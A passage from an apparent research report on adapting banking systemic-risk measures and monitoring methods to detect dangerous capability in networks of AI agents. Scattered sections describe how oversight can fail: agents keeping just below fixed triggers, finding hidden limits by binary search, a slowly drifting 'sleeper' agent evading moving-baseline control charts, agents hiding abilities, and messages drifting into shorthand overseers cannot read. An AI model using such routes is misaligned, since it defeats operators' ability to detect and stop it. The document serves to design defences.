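ΔCoVaR also handles copies better than the attribution methods do. When a large bank splits into ten identical smaller ones, each keeps the original's ΔCoVaR, because the ten will tend to fail together. Adrian and Brunnermeier call such banks "systemic as a herd". With ten copies of an agent that can each carry out an attack, leave-one-out gives every copy a score of zero. But if evaluators don't know whether the copies can carry out the attack, seeing any one succeed shows them that all ten can, so every copy deserves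 a high score. An upgrade test can do the same only if evaluators upgrade all the agents that use the same model together, as happens when a developer replaces a model.

### Expected shortfall and SRISK

VaR marks where a bank's worst losses begin, and *expected shortfall* is the average loss beyond that point. Two banks can have the same VaR of 12%, while one loses 14% on average in its worst weeks and the other loses 40%.

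*Measuring Systemic Risk* (Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues, 2010) applied this idea to the whole system. A bank's *marginal expected shortfall* is its loss when the system's losses are worst. Its *systemic expected shortfall* is its tendency to be short of capital when the whole system is. Capital is roughly what a bank would have left after paying its debts, so it absorbs losses.

Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, estimate the capital that a firm would lack after the stock market fell by more than 10% in a month:

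$$\text{SRISK} = kD - (1-k)\,W\,(1-L).$$

Here $D$ is the firm's debt, $W$ is the market value of its shares, $L$ is the fraction of that value it would expect to lose in the crisis, and $k$ is the capital it should hold as a fraction of its assets, which they set at 8%. A bank with $900 billion of debt and shares worth $100 billion needs $80 billion of capital, so it has $20 billion to spare. If its shares lost 40% of their value in the crisis, it would need $76.8 billion but have only $60 billion, leaving it $16.8 billion short.

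Brownlees and Engle measure the risk of the whole system by adding up banks' capital shortfalls and leaving out the surpluses, since a healthy bank's spare capital probably wouldn't reach a failing one in a crisis.

The closest counterpart for agents may be the ability to supervise them. Suppose a firm's staff can check 1,000 agent actions a day. The agents normally take 700 actions that need checking but would take 1,400 during an attack, leaving the firm 400 checks short. If another firm had 200 checks to spare but its staff couldn't review the first firm's agents, the shortfall across both firms would still be 400, not 200. This shortfall measures how well prepared the operators are, and has little to do with how capable the agents are.

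### DebtRank

Stefano Battiston and colleagues introduced DebtRank in 2012 to follow losses along the loans between banks. Let $W_{ij}$ be the share of bank $j$'s capital that it would lose if bank $i$ failed, and let $h_j$ be the share that it has lost so far. In each round,

$$h_j \leftarrow \min\Bigl(1,\; h_j + \sum_i W_{ij}\,h_i\Bigr),$$

where the sum covers only banks that first suffered losses in the previous round. Each bank passes on its distress once, which stops the same loss from going round in circles.

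Suppose bank B has lent half of its capital to bank A, and bank C has lent 10% of its capital to A and 40% to B. Then A fails, and its lenders recover nothing.

| Capital lost | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| After one round | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| After two rounds | 100% | 50% | 30% |

B survives but has lost half its capital, so DebtRank treats B's debt to C as having lost half its value. This costs C another 20% of its capital. If B makes up 30% of the system's economic value and C makes up 20%, A's DebtRank is $0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, meaning that A's failure threatens 21% of the system's value beyond A itself. Counting only the loans to A would have given 17%.

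For agents, $W_{ij}$ could be the fraction by which agent $j$'s success rate falls when agent $i$ gives it wrong answers. Evaluators could measure this by feeding faulty output to one agent at a time. They could then run the same calculation to find the agents whose errors would spread furthest, and the operator could check those agents' work first. Similar tests could use malicious instructions instead of errors.

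### The Basel score

Since 2014, regulators have published scores for the world's most important banks. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, sets out the method in its standard *Global systemically important banks*. The score combines 13 indicators in five equally weighted categories. The last column of the table gives possible counterparts for an agent or a service that agents use.

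| Category | What it covers for banks | Possible counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | Share of all jobs |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims and liabilities abroad | Share of work done for other owners |
| Interconnectedness | Money owed to and by other financial firms, and securities issued | Share of messages and payments between agents |
| Substitutability | Payments, custody of assets, underwriting and trading | Jobs that fail when an ordinary substitute replaces the agent |
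| Complexity | Derivatives, hard-to-value assets and securities held for trading | Number of tools, permissions and sub-agents |

A bank that accounts for 3% of an indicator's total scores 300 basis points on that indicator. The committee averages the indicator scores within each category, then averages the category scores. Any bank with a final score above 130 has to hold extra capital, and higher scores bring larger requirements.

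Suppose an agent that verifies identities does only 1% of the jobs in a marketplace, which gives it 100 points for size. It scores 400 for work across owners, 600 for interconnectedness, 500 for substitutability and 50 for complexity. Its overall score is 330, far above the banking cutoff, although a ranking by size would put it near the bottom.

The equal weights are the committee's judgement. In 2013 it found that substitutability had more influence than intended, and capped that category at 500 points. Supervisors can also add banks that score below the cutoff. A bank's home supervisor needs stronger evidence to argue for a lower capital requirement than for a higher one. A similar rule would be sensible for AI developers that dispute their ratings.

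Because the score is a share of a total, it can't show that the total has grown. If every agent in a network became twice as capable, all their scores could stay the same. The score also estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do, but not how likely the failure is. The score could therefore help a regulator decide which agents to examine first, but not whether the network had crossed a threshold.

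### Stress tests

In a stress test, supervisors calculate whether a bank would survive a severe but plausible scenario, such as a deep recession. A *reverse stress test* starts with the bank's failure and looks for scenarios that would cause it. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that reverse tests are especially important for AI agents because nobody can list all the dangerous scenarios in advance. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, but the monograph is preliminary and gives only their own views.

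Reverse stress tests are applied to harm, and evaluators could also apply them to ability. Suppose a system needs to solve 80 tasks to count as general, and the clinic network solves 60. With ten times the budget it solves 68, with a better orchestrator 74, and with both 82. Two plausible changes would therefore take it over the threshold, and the operator can watch for them. This is probably the most useful method to borrow from banking, because it shows how far the network is from the threshold instead of giving a verdict that may soon be out of date. It covers only the changes that evaluators think to test.

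### Shapley shares of system risk

The economists Nikola Tarashev, Claudio Borio and Kostas Tsatsaronis proposed using the Shapley value to divide the banking system's risk among its members. If that risk is measured by, for example, the system's expected shortfall, a bank's share can reflect both its own risk and its tendency to fail at the same time as others.

Economists can calculate the risk of any subset of banks from one statistical model of how the banks' losses move together. Evaluators have no such model for agents, so they would have to run each subset of agents, or a sample of the subsets. Otherwise, the calculation is the same as the one evaluators could use to divide a network's success among its agents, and it has the same weakness when the network contains copies of an agent.

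### What data each measure needs

| Measure | Data for banks | Data for agents |
|---|---|---|
| ΔCoVaR | Years of share prices | Test results for the network with each agent upgraded |
| SRISK | Share prices and debts | Number of actions that need checking, and the staff available to check them |
| DebtRank | Loans between banks, and each bank's capital | A map of which agents rely on which, and tests with faulty inputs |
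| Basel score | Reports from every large bank | A full count of activity in the network |
| Stress test | Details of each bank's assets and debts | A copy of the network to run under changed conditions |
| Shapley shares | A model of how banks' losses move together | Test results for many coalitions |

Banks have share prices, audited accounts and a legal duty to report. Under the Basel standard, banks with exposures above €200 billion have to publish all 13 indicators. The Basel Committee (2025) also published the totals used to calculate that year's scores, which are needed to check a bank's share. Agents have almost none of this. A company that runs its own network could collect the data in the last column, but in an open ecosystem nobody could calculate a Basel-style score, because nobody knows the totals.

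Evaluators have one advantage over bank supervisors, who can't make a bank fail as an experiment. An evaluator with a copy of a network can make an agent fail, or upgrade it, as often as needed. The evaluator can then see what the change caused, which supervisors can't learn from share prices.

Publishing the method can also change behaviour. The Basel Committee discloses its cutoff so that banks can see how their actions affect the capital they must hold. For agent markets, Tomašev and colleagues recommend keeping the trigger conditions hidden and changing, because they expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed limit, for example by slowing their transactions. The two cases differ because a bank that reduces its loans to other banks becomes less connected, but an agent that spreads its transactions over a longer period may be as capable as before.

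### How well the measures work for banks

ΔCoVaR doesn't distinguish between losses that spread across banks and losses with a common cause. Two banks that own the same kind of mortgages, for example, will lose money in the same weeks even if neither affects the other. Adrian and Brunnermeier acknowledge this limit and say regulators should not use ΔCoVaR as an explicit target or to set taxes on systemic risk.

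The estimates also depend on very few bad weeks. The data cover 1,823 financial firms between 1971 and 2013, with an average of 736 weeks per firm, so the worst 1% is only about seven weeks. An agent network's models and partners can change completely in much less than 736 weeks. Evaluators could rerun a test instead of waiting, but they would need about 700 runs to get seven results in the network's top 1%.

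Risk often builds up while markets are calm, so measures based on current prices can be low just before a crisis. Adrian and Brunnermeier therefore built a forward-looking version that uses slower-moving facts, such as a bank's size and its debt relative to its capital. They report that its value at the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of realised ΔCoVaR during the crisis. In their 2011 draft, they had claimed more than half, but of "realized covariances", a different quantity. Both figures concern how closely firms' losses moved together, and don't show that anyone could have predicted which banks would fail.

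An agent version could try to predict later incidents from facts such as how many tools, permissions and outside partners a network has. But Adrian and Brunnermeier had several financial crises to learn from, while investigators have documented very few serious incidents involving groups of agents.

SRISK has a better forecasting record, according to its creators, Brownlees and Engle. By early 2005, more than three years before Lehman Brothers collapsed, it ranked Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman among the top contributors to systemic risk. Firms' SRISK before the crisis also helped predict which of them received capital from the Federal Reserve, and rises in total SRISK predicted falls in industrial production. Brownlees and Engle point out that Acharya and colleagues' systemic expected shortfall can't give this kind of warning, because estimating it requires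 data from a crisis that has already happened.

FEDS Notes (2020), from a Federal Reserve research series, argues that SRISK is generally too low because it counts a surplus as a negative shortfall. If a bank would lack $30 billion in half of all crises and have $10 billion to spare in the other half, its average shortfall is $10 billion when the surplus is subtracted and $15 billion when it counts as zero. Iyengar, Luo and colleagues (2017) criticise SRISK for relying on stock prices with little validation against firms' financial statements.

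SRISK's rankings remain stable when Brownlees and Engle vary its settings within reasonable ranges, but agree only modestly with those of other risk measures. Earlier work they cite found that SRISK ranked American banks much as official stress tests did when both measured capital against total assets. The rankings differed substantially when the tests gave riskier assets more weight, and differed even more in Europe. Rankings of agents would probably depend on the choice of method at least as much as these rankings of well-studied banks do.

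The Basel Committee considers its indicators more robust than measures based on models or a few market variables. The score based on them is not meant to forecast bank failures.

### A risk model for AI agents

Nagaraj and Lee have gone furthest in adapting banking tools to agents. Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the money they would lose and the amount at stake. A $1 million loan with a 2% chance of default and a 40% loss if it defaults has an expected loss of $8,000. For an agent, Nagaraj and Lee multiply the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its "blast radius", or how much the action can reach.

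If an agent has a probability $h$ of taking a harmful action at each step, the probability that it does so at least once in $T$ steps is

$$1-(1-h)^T.$$

With a 0.1% risk per step, the cumulative risk is 9.5% over 100 steps and 18.1% over 200. Nagaraj and Lee say that doubling the number of steps more than doubles the risk, but their formula gives slightly less than double.

Nagaraj and Lee warn that multiplying the averages underestimates harm, because one attack can make harmful actions more likely, more widespread and harder to undo. In their simulation, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages. Attacks occurred in 3% of the simulated episodes but caused 98% of the worst 1% of episodes. They chose the simulation's inputs themselves, and say that estimating real values from data on deployed agents is the central unsolved problem.

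The main concern is that many agents run on the same model. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of failing in any month. If the failures are unrelated, about ten agents fail each month. If they come from a flaw in a shared model, all 1,000 might fail in one month out of a hundred and none in the others. The average is the same, but adding more agents with the same model does nothing to prevent them all from failing together. Using different models reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because agents that defer to one another under stress can still fail at the same time.

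Banks survive losses by holding capital, and Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have no equivalent. Leaked data, lost money and broken rules can't be measured in a common unit, and staff time for reviewing actions can't substitute for the ability to undo them. Some harm can't be undone at all, and they conclude that only prevention works against it, either by removing an agent's ability to take the dangerous action or by limiting dependence on a single model.

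This conclusion follows largely from their assumptions, one of which is that review can't intercept an irreversible action. But a company could prevent some irreversible losses by requiring a person to approve each large payment before it goes out. Their argument is stronger against checks made after an action. It also supports testing networks before deployment instead of relying on monitoring alone.

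### Losses and abilities

The biggest problem with the analogy is that systemic risk measures in banking track losses, while detecting a general or dangerous network mostly requires measuring abilities. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), which borrows the term "systemic risk" from finance to classify the dangers of interacting agents, also covers only negative events. A network may gradually become general without causing a crisis that such a measure could detect.

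Losses and abilities also combine differently. DebtRank adds up the losses a bank suffers through each of its loans. The lethal trifecta is dangerous only when all three ingredients are present, so adding up their separate effects gives zero. Spera's map can represent such a rule, but DebtRank can't, because each of its links runs from one bank to another.

The same applies to upgrades. If an attack needs both a better planner and a better coder, upgrading either one alone scores zero, and the danger appears only when evaluators upgrade both.

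The banking measures fit best where the worry is a loss that spreads, such as one agent's mistake reaching hundreds of others or a flaw in a model that most of the network uses. The idea of shared exposure could also help evaluators track what a network is able to do. When most of its agents run on one model, a better version can improve all of them on the same day, so a regulator that knew each model's share of the agents would know which releases call for retesting the network.

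## How could a crossing be detected in practice, and by whom?

Evaluators can look for a crossing by testing groups of agents, or by watching a working network for signs that its abilities have changed. Tests give stronger evidence because they measure ability directly, but evaluators need control of the agents or a copy of them. Evaluators can also monitor networks that nobody can copy, but the signals are indirect and most alarms would probably be false.

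### Testing coalitions

Suppose a company runs 30 agents and wants to know whether any five of them could together carry out a dangerous task. Evaluators could do this:

1. Choose tasks that skilled people have completed but single agents usually fail.
2. Pick teams of agents to test.
3. Give each team the same total budget and time limit as the best single agent.
4. Retest the best teams on new tasks.
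5. Repeat the whole test every few months, and whenever the models or the orchestrator change.

Picking which teams to test is the hardest part. Thirty agents can form 142,506 different teams of five, and trying each team once on each of 20 tasks would take about 2.9 million runs. Counting teams of every size, there are more than a billion.

Evaluators can shorten the list of teams to test by treating copies as interchangeable. If the company has five copies each of six types of agent, there are only 252 different teams of five, although copies become less alike as they save different notes. Evaluators can also use message records to start with agents that already work together. But the records leave out teams that haven't formed yet, which a new orchestrator could create overnight. A map of abilities like Spera's can identify some of these teams by finding agents that together have all the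 abilities a harmful rule requires.

Random sampling can show that dangerous teams are rare, but it can't rule them out. If 300 random teams all fail, evaluators can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of teams would succeed. But with 142,506 possible teams, as many as 1,425 could still succeed, and an attacker needs to find only one of them.

Testing larger groups can make the search much shorter. Suppose a task needs three particular agents from a pool of 30. A random team of five contains all three only 0.25% of the time, so evaluators would have to test about 1,200 teams for a 95% chance of including them. A random group of 15 contains them 11% of the time, so 26 groups are enough for the same chance. Once a group succeeds, evaluators can find the three in 15 more tests by removing its members one at a time and putting back any whose absence makes the group fail. Medical laboratories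 save tests in a similar way by pooling blood samples. With agents, the method works only if the group succeeds reliably and the extra agents don't get in the way, which they often do. Otherwise a group can fail even though it contains all three.

When evaluators test many teams, some may also score well by luck. If each of the 252 teams has a true success rate of 50%, there is a 78% chance that at least one will solve 16 or more of 20 tasks. An evaluator who reported only the best score would wrongly conclude that a team can solve 80% of tasks. Retesting the top team on new tasks corrects this error. Evaluators should also retest the best single agent, because its score may be inflated in the same way.

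Repeated tests can show a trend. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the "task-complexity frontier", the hardest tasks that the best coalitions can do. Suppose the best coalitions can reliably do tasks that take a person 8 hours in January, 12 hours in April and 18 hours in July. If the frontier keeps growing by half every quarter, it will pass 40 hours the following January. Every round should also test the best current single agent and one old single agent, which gives the trend a fixed baseline.

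*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes further problems. Agents adapt to one another during a test, and the same starting point can lead to different results, so evaluators need to repeat each test many times. Existing benchmarks keep costs down by simplifying the environment, which leaves a wide gap between the test and real use. Reid and colleagues also point out that one success shows that an agent has an ability, while showing that it lacks one would take exhaustive testing, and the agent may be hiding the ability. This asymmetry also applies to groups of agents.

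### Published tests of groups

Of the group tests that laboratories have published, Anthropic's 45-agent search for security flaws comes closest to a test of dangerous collective capability, because it measured a harmful skill and compared the swarm with independent agents. However, the comparison was uneven, and Anthropic did not check the result against a stated threshold. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 with up to 100 agents are closer to a scaling curve.

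Academic benchmarks vary the network more systematically. AgentsNet connects agents in a network, lets each one message only its neighbours, and gives the group five coordination problems, such as electing a leader or reaching a consensus. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) runs these problems on networks of different shapes and sizes. A group that elects a leader quickly might also be good at organising an attack, but the benchmark doesn't measure that.

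In each of these tests, a single developer or research team assembled the group. Testing a network of agents with different owners would require the owners to bring their agents to a shared environment. Reid and colleagues say several projects are developing such environments.

### Signals from a live network

Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for several signals in an agent market. Each of them could also have an innocent cause.

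| Signal | Innocent cause |
|---|---|
| The best coalitions complete harder tasks | Customers have started to submit harder tasks |
| New collaborations produce new abilities more often | A company has launched a product that connects its agents |
| A stable, closely connected group forms | A team has a long project |
| Problem-solving jumps while agents gather resources and coordinate more | A large customer has placed an urgent order |
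| Success rates on benchmark tasks spike | The answers have leaked |

Besides slowing or pausing activity, the market could automatically quarantine the agents responsible for a signal and limit their resources. In an emergency, the operator could disable high-risk tools, such as those that let agents modify themselves. After a pause, the market would resume full operation only once someone had worked out what happened and contained any danger.

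Normal levels of activity can shift quickly. Reid and colleagues cite a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the share of servers offering tools through the Model Context Protocol that showed signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. A trigger based on how fast agents create tools would have needed constant adjustment during that year.

Reid and colleagues, like Tomašev and colleagues, recommend hiding the triggers. But agents can find a hidden limit by trial and error. If the limit is between 0 and 1,000 transactions a minute, an agent that halves the range each time can find it in about ten attempts. The operator could change the limit at random every day, so an agent would have to stay well below it. Secrecy also makes it harder for an owner to contest a wrongful shutdown, so an independent auditor should probably know the rules.

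### Finding clusters in the interaction graph

To look for a stable group, or "intelligence core", an operator can draw an interaction graph, with agents as points and their exchanges as links, and have a program divide it into clusters. One common method scores each possible division by its *modularity*,

$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $m$ is the number of links in the graph, $L_c$ is the number inside cluster $c$, and $d_c$ is the number of link ends attached to its members. The first term is the share of links that fall inside the cluster, and the second is the share expected by chance. Suppose eight agents form two groups of four. Each agent is linked to the other three in its group, and one link joins the groups. Dividing them into the two groups gives a score of $2 \times (6/13 - 1/4) = 0.42$, while treating all eight as one cluster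 gives zero. The program tries many divisions and keeps the one with the highest score.

The operator can repeat this every week to see which clusters last. If a cluster contains agents A, B, C and D one week and A, B, C and E the next, three of the five agents are in both, an overlap of 60%.

A dense cluster of agents doesn't necessarily have any special ability. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that the task determines the shape of the graph of links between agents. When everyone had to reconcile one shared specification, almost every agent had links to all the others. When each agent had to agree only with its neighbours in a chain, the graph was very sparse. In one case, 16 agents averaged 0.28 links each, out of a possible 15. An alarm for dense clusters would therefore go off for a team editing a document and could miss five specialists who each carry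 out one step of an attack.

Clusters of short-lived agents look less stable than they are. If an orchestrator deletes its workers every night and starts new ones every morning, the overlap from day to day is zero, even if the same project continues for months. *DIG to Heal* (2026) offers a partial solution. It builds a graph from the record of a run, with a separate point for each period of an agent's activity and for each exchange, so an investigator can follow the work from one agent to the next. The method is for diagnosing failures of cooperation, so using it to detect growing ability would be a new application.

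Agents are hard to count by name, because ten copies can share one name and look like a single busy agent, while one program can use ten names and look like a team. Grouping agents by owner, model and role would help, but only if that information is accurate.

### Detecting a change in behaviour

A change-point method is used to find the point where a series of measurements starts to behave differently. Suppose a network's weekly scores are 60, 61, 59, 60, 68, 67, 69 and 68. The average rises from 60 in the first four weeks to 68 in the last four. If the order were random, the four highest scores would fall in the last four weeks only once in 70 times, so something probably changed.

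Agents produce text and actions as well as scores, which makes the comparison harder. Tomašev and colleagues point to a method from Bridgeford and Helm (2025), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, which needs no access to the agents' inner workings. The method has four steps:

- Ask every agent the same questions at two dates, many times each.
- Convert each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers have similar numbers, and average each agent's answers to each question.
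- Place every agent at each date on a map with a few dimensions, so that agents that answer alike are close together.
- Measure how far an agent moved between the dates, then shuffle its answers from both dates and check how often it appears to move as far by chance.

They also test whole groups by comparing each group's positions on the map at the two dates, then randomly swapping the dates for some agents and repeating the comparison.

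Bridgeford and Helm tried this on 99 simulated members of the US Congress, each a small language model that could look up that politician's tweets. They questioned the agents at 14 dates between 2018 and 2024 about public health, politics and sweets. Answers about public health changed most in the two years after COVID-19 began, while answers about sweets showed no such pattern. This suggests that the method can detect the effects of a real event. In separate simulations with a target false positive rate of 5%, the test for single agents had a rate of 5–10%, while the group test stayed close to 5%.

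The method's main limitation for detecting a crossing is that it detects changes in answers, which may have nothing to do with ability. An agent that has learned to break into servers may give the same answers about sweets as before. Bridgeford and Helm acknowledge that there is no principled way to tell whether a set of questions is broad enough. Questioning agents separately also misses changes in how they work together. Puelma Touzel likewise argues that better coordination alone can push a network through a transition that tests of each agent would miss. Evaluators could avoid this problem by testing the whole group as one agent.

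The group test also depends on comparing the same agents at both dates, which is impossible if they existed for only an hour. In the harder simulations, a version that ignored the pairing detected almost nothing. Copies can make the evidence for a change look stronger than it is. If 100 copies share a memory and one false note changes all their answers, the test counts 100 changes instead of one. With only five agents, the test can't reach the usual 5% significance level. There are 32 ways to swap their dates, and swapping everyone gives the same result as swapping no one, so the lowest possible $p$-value is 2/32, or about 6%.

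### Fixed and moving baselines

Agents that learn will change all the time, so an operator needs to know how much change is normal. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, adapted a tool that factories use to monitor production. A control chart calculates the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of past measurements, and raises an alarm when a new one falls outside

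$$\mu \pm k\sigma.$$

A larger $k$ gives fewer false alarms but misses more real changes. The past measurements can come from a fixed period or from a window that moves forward with time.

Helm and colleagues simulated five agents that asked one another questions, some with changing answers. With a fixed baseline, the chart raised repeated alarms as the agents learned. With a moving baseline of 200 steps, it raised few. They then added a "sleeper" agent that began giving useless answers. The chart clearly detected the change when it happened over 10 steps. When the change took 800 steps, the chart's limits moved along with the system and it mostly missed the change, although the other agents' accuracy fell and stayed lower. They conjecture that every monitor faces this tradeoff.

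The same thing could happen as a network's ability grows. Suppose a network scores 60 on a test and improves by 0.2 points a week, while chance moves the weekly results by about two points. If the baseline is the average of the last 20 weeks and $k$ is 3, each new score is on average only about two points above the baseline, but an alarm requires a gap of more than six points. After two years the network would score about 81, possibly without any alarm.

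The fixed baseline's "false" alarms may help detect a crossing. Helm and colleagues count alarms caused by honest learning as mistakes because they are looking for sabotage, but honest learning could also make a network dangerous. An operator could therefore use a moving baseline to catch sudden jumps and a fixed limit to catch slow growth.

### How often would an alarm be right?

Suppose a network has a 0.1% chance of crossing a threshold in a given week, and an alarm goes off in 95% of the weeks when this happens and in 1% of the weeks when it doesn't. The table shows the expected results over 100,000 weeks.

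| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network crosses | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Network doesn't cross | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. Crossings are so rare that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. At the 5% and 10% false-positive rates that Bridgeford and Helm found for single agents, only about 2% and 1% of alarms would be correct.

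These inputs are invented, and nobody can measure a detector's sensitivity to real crossings without a set of confirmed ones. Evaluators could create substitutes by giving a copy of a network a much better orchestrator, then check whether the detector raises an alarm.

Requiring several signals at once reduces false alarms but misses more crossings. Suppose three signals each appear in 80% of real crossings and 5% of ordinary weeks. If they are independent, all three appear together in 51% of crossings and 0.0125% of ordinary weeks. An alarm that requires all three would be right about 80% of the time but would miss about half the crossings. In practice, the signals would often appear together for a harmless reason, such as a large order, so the alarm would be right less often.

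A second test is a better way to follow up an alarm. If it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, two alarms in a row are right about 90% of the time. But if it repeats half of the first test's false alarms, perhaps because both rely on the same logs, two alarms are right only about 15% of the time. Testing coalitions on a copy of the network is a good follow-up because it uses different evidence.

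The response should depend on the probability $p$ that the alarm is right. If $H$ is the harm that a pause would prevent and $C$ is the loss it would cause, pausing is worthwhile when $pH > C$. At 9%, the harm has to be about 11 times the loss, and at 90% about 1.1 times. So a first alarm might justify copying the network for testing, keeping more detailed logs and temporarily preventing agents from creating others, while a confirmed alarm could justify a full pause. If failing to pause could kill thousands of people, though, pausing at the first alarm may be reasonable.

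The agents that attacked Hugging Face used their message board for less than a week, so a weekly check could have come too late. Hourly checks with the same 1% false-positive rate would produce about 1.7 false alarms a week for each network. Reid and colleagues suggest delaying market transactions to give people more time to respond, but delays also make the agents less useful.

### One operator

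Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under shared rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single operator is by far the best placed to detect a crossing because it can log every message, copy the agents and stop them. According to *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025), some test environments already record interaction graphs and measure which agents have the most influence. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, labels each message with its origin, so investigators can reconstruct what led to what.

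A system's owner can miss a problem, as happened with the ExploitGym agents' message board. Messages may also become harder to read if agents drift towards shorthand that people don't understand. The interaction graph could still be built, because it requires only the sender, recipient and time of each message.

An operator also has commercial reasons to play down a crossing. Outside evaluators with access to its records can reduce this problem, as METR and Redwood Research did when they investigated the Hugging Face incident.

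### Shared platforms

When several firms' agents meet on one platform, each firm sees only its own agents and the platform sees only the traffic between them. If firm A's agent plans an attack, firm B's agent writes the code and firm C's agent runs it, each firm's logs may look harmless.

Reid and colleagues recommend several remedies, which the platform or its members could agree on. Each agent would have an identifier linked to a responsible person or company. Each firm would sign the records of its agents' actions, which commits the firm to its account but doesn't prove that the actions happened. The firms would keep these records in a shared log that shows any tampering. They would also report incidents to one another, test their agents together and pool data for monitoring.

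Banking offers a precedent for pooling data privately. In a 2025 trial run by Swift, the international payments network, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Patterns of fraud are familiar, but nobody yet knows what pattern a dangerous network of agents would leave.

Companies that provide models or process payments can see some agent activity across platforms. A model provider can see the requests that every customer's agents send to its service, but not those from agents that run on another company's model or a downloaded one. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks on both sides recognise when an agent has made a purchase. Such a system could record some of the links between agents and businesses.

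### Open networks

In an open network, no one sees the whole network. Reid and colleagues say there is no platform between the participants from which to monitor them, and no operator to do it. They say methods for combining partial views are at an early stage.

Voluntary monitoring would miss much of the network. If the owners of a random half of all agents shared their records, investigators would see both ends of only a quarter of the links and would have only a 3% chance of seeing every member of a given group of five. The owners of a dangerous group would also be the least likely to take part.

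Identity is a more basic problem. Security researchers could link the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to only about 17,000 people, roughly 88 agents per person. Anyone who can create identities freely can make one agent look like many, or abandon an identity after it triggers an alarm. Technical standards for agent identifiers exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues identifiers to agents across the open internet. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically. Cancelling an identifier is also difficult because there is no reliable way to notify everyone who might check it.

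| Remedy | State in August 2026, according to Reid and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | Standards are mature, but no widely trusted issuer exists |
| Shared logs | Firms that agree on common rules could build them |
| Pooled monitoring | Possible on a platform, but open networks lack the infrastructure |
| Joint tests | Several projects are developing environments |
| Incident databases | They exist, but mostly contain failures that are already public |
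| Stopping a whole open network | No agreed procedure |

Tomašev and colleagues avoid most of these problems by assuming a controlled market, separate from the open internet, in which every agent has a registered identity and a verified legal owner. They say many of their measures are not yet fully developed. Their proposals could work for a company or platform that can exclude agents that don't comply, but they can't be applied to agents that never joined.

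Even if someone detected a crossing in an open network, it's unclear who could stop it. Platforms would all have to halt at once, and Reid and colleagues say no standards body has brought their operators together to arrange this. They also say it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for triggering such a halt, so an operator facing an alarm that is probably false would have a strong reason to wait.
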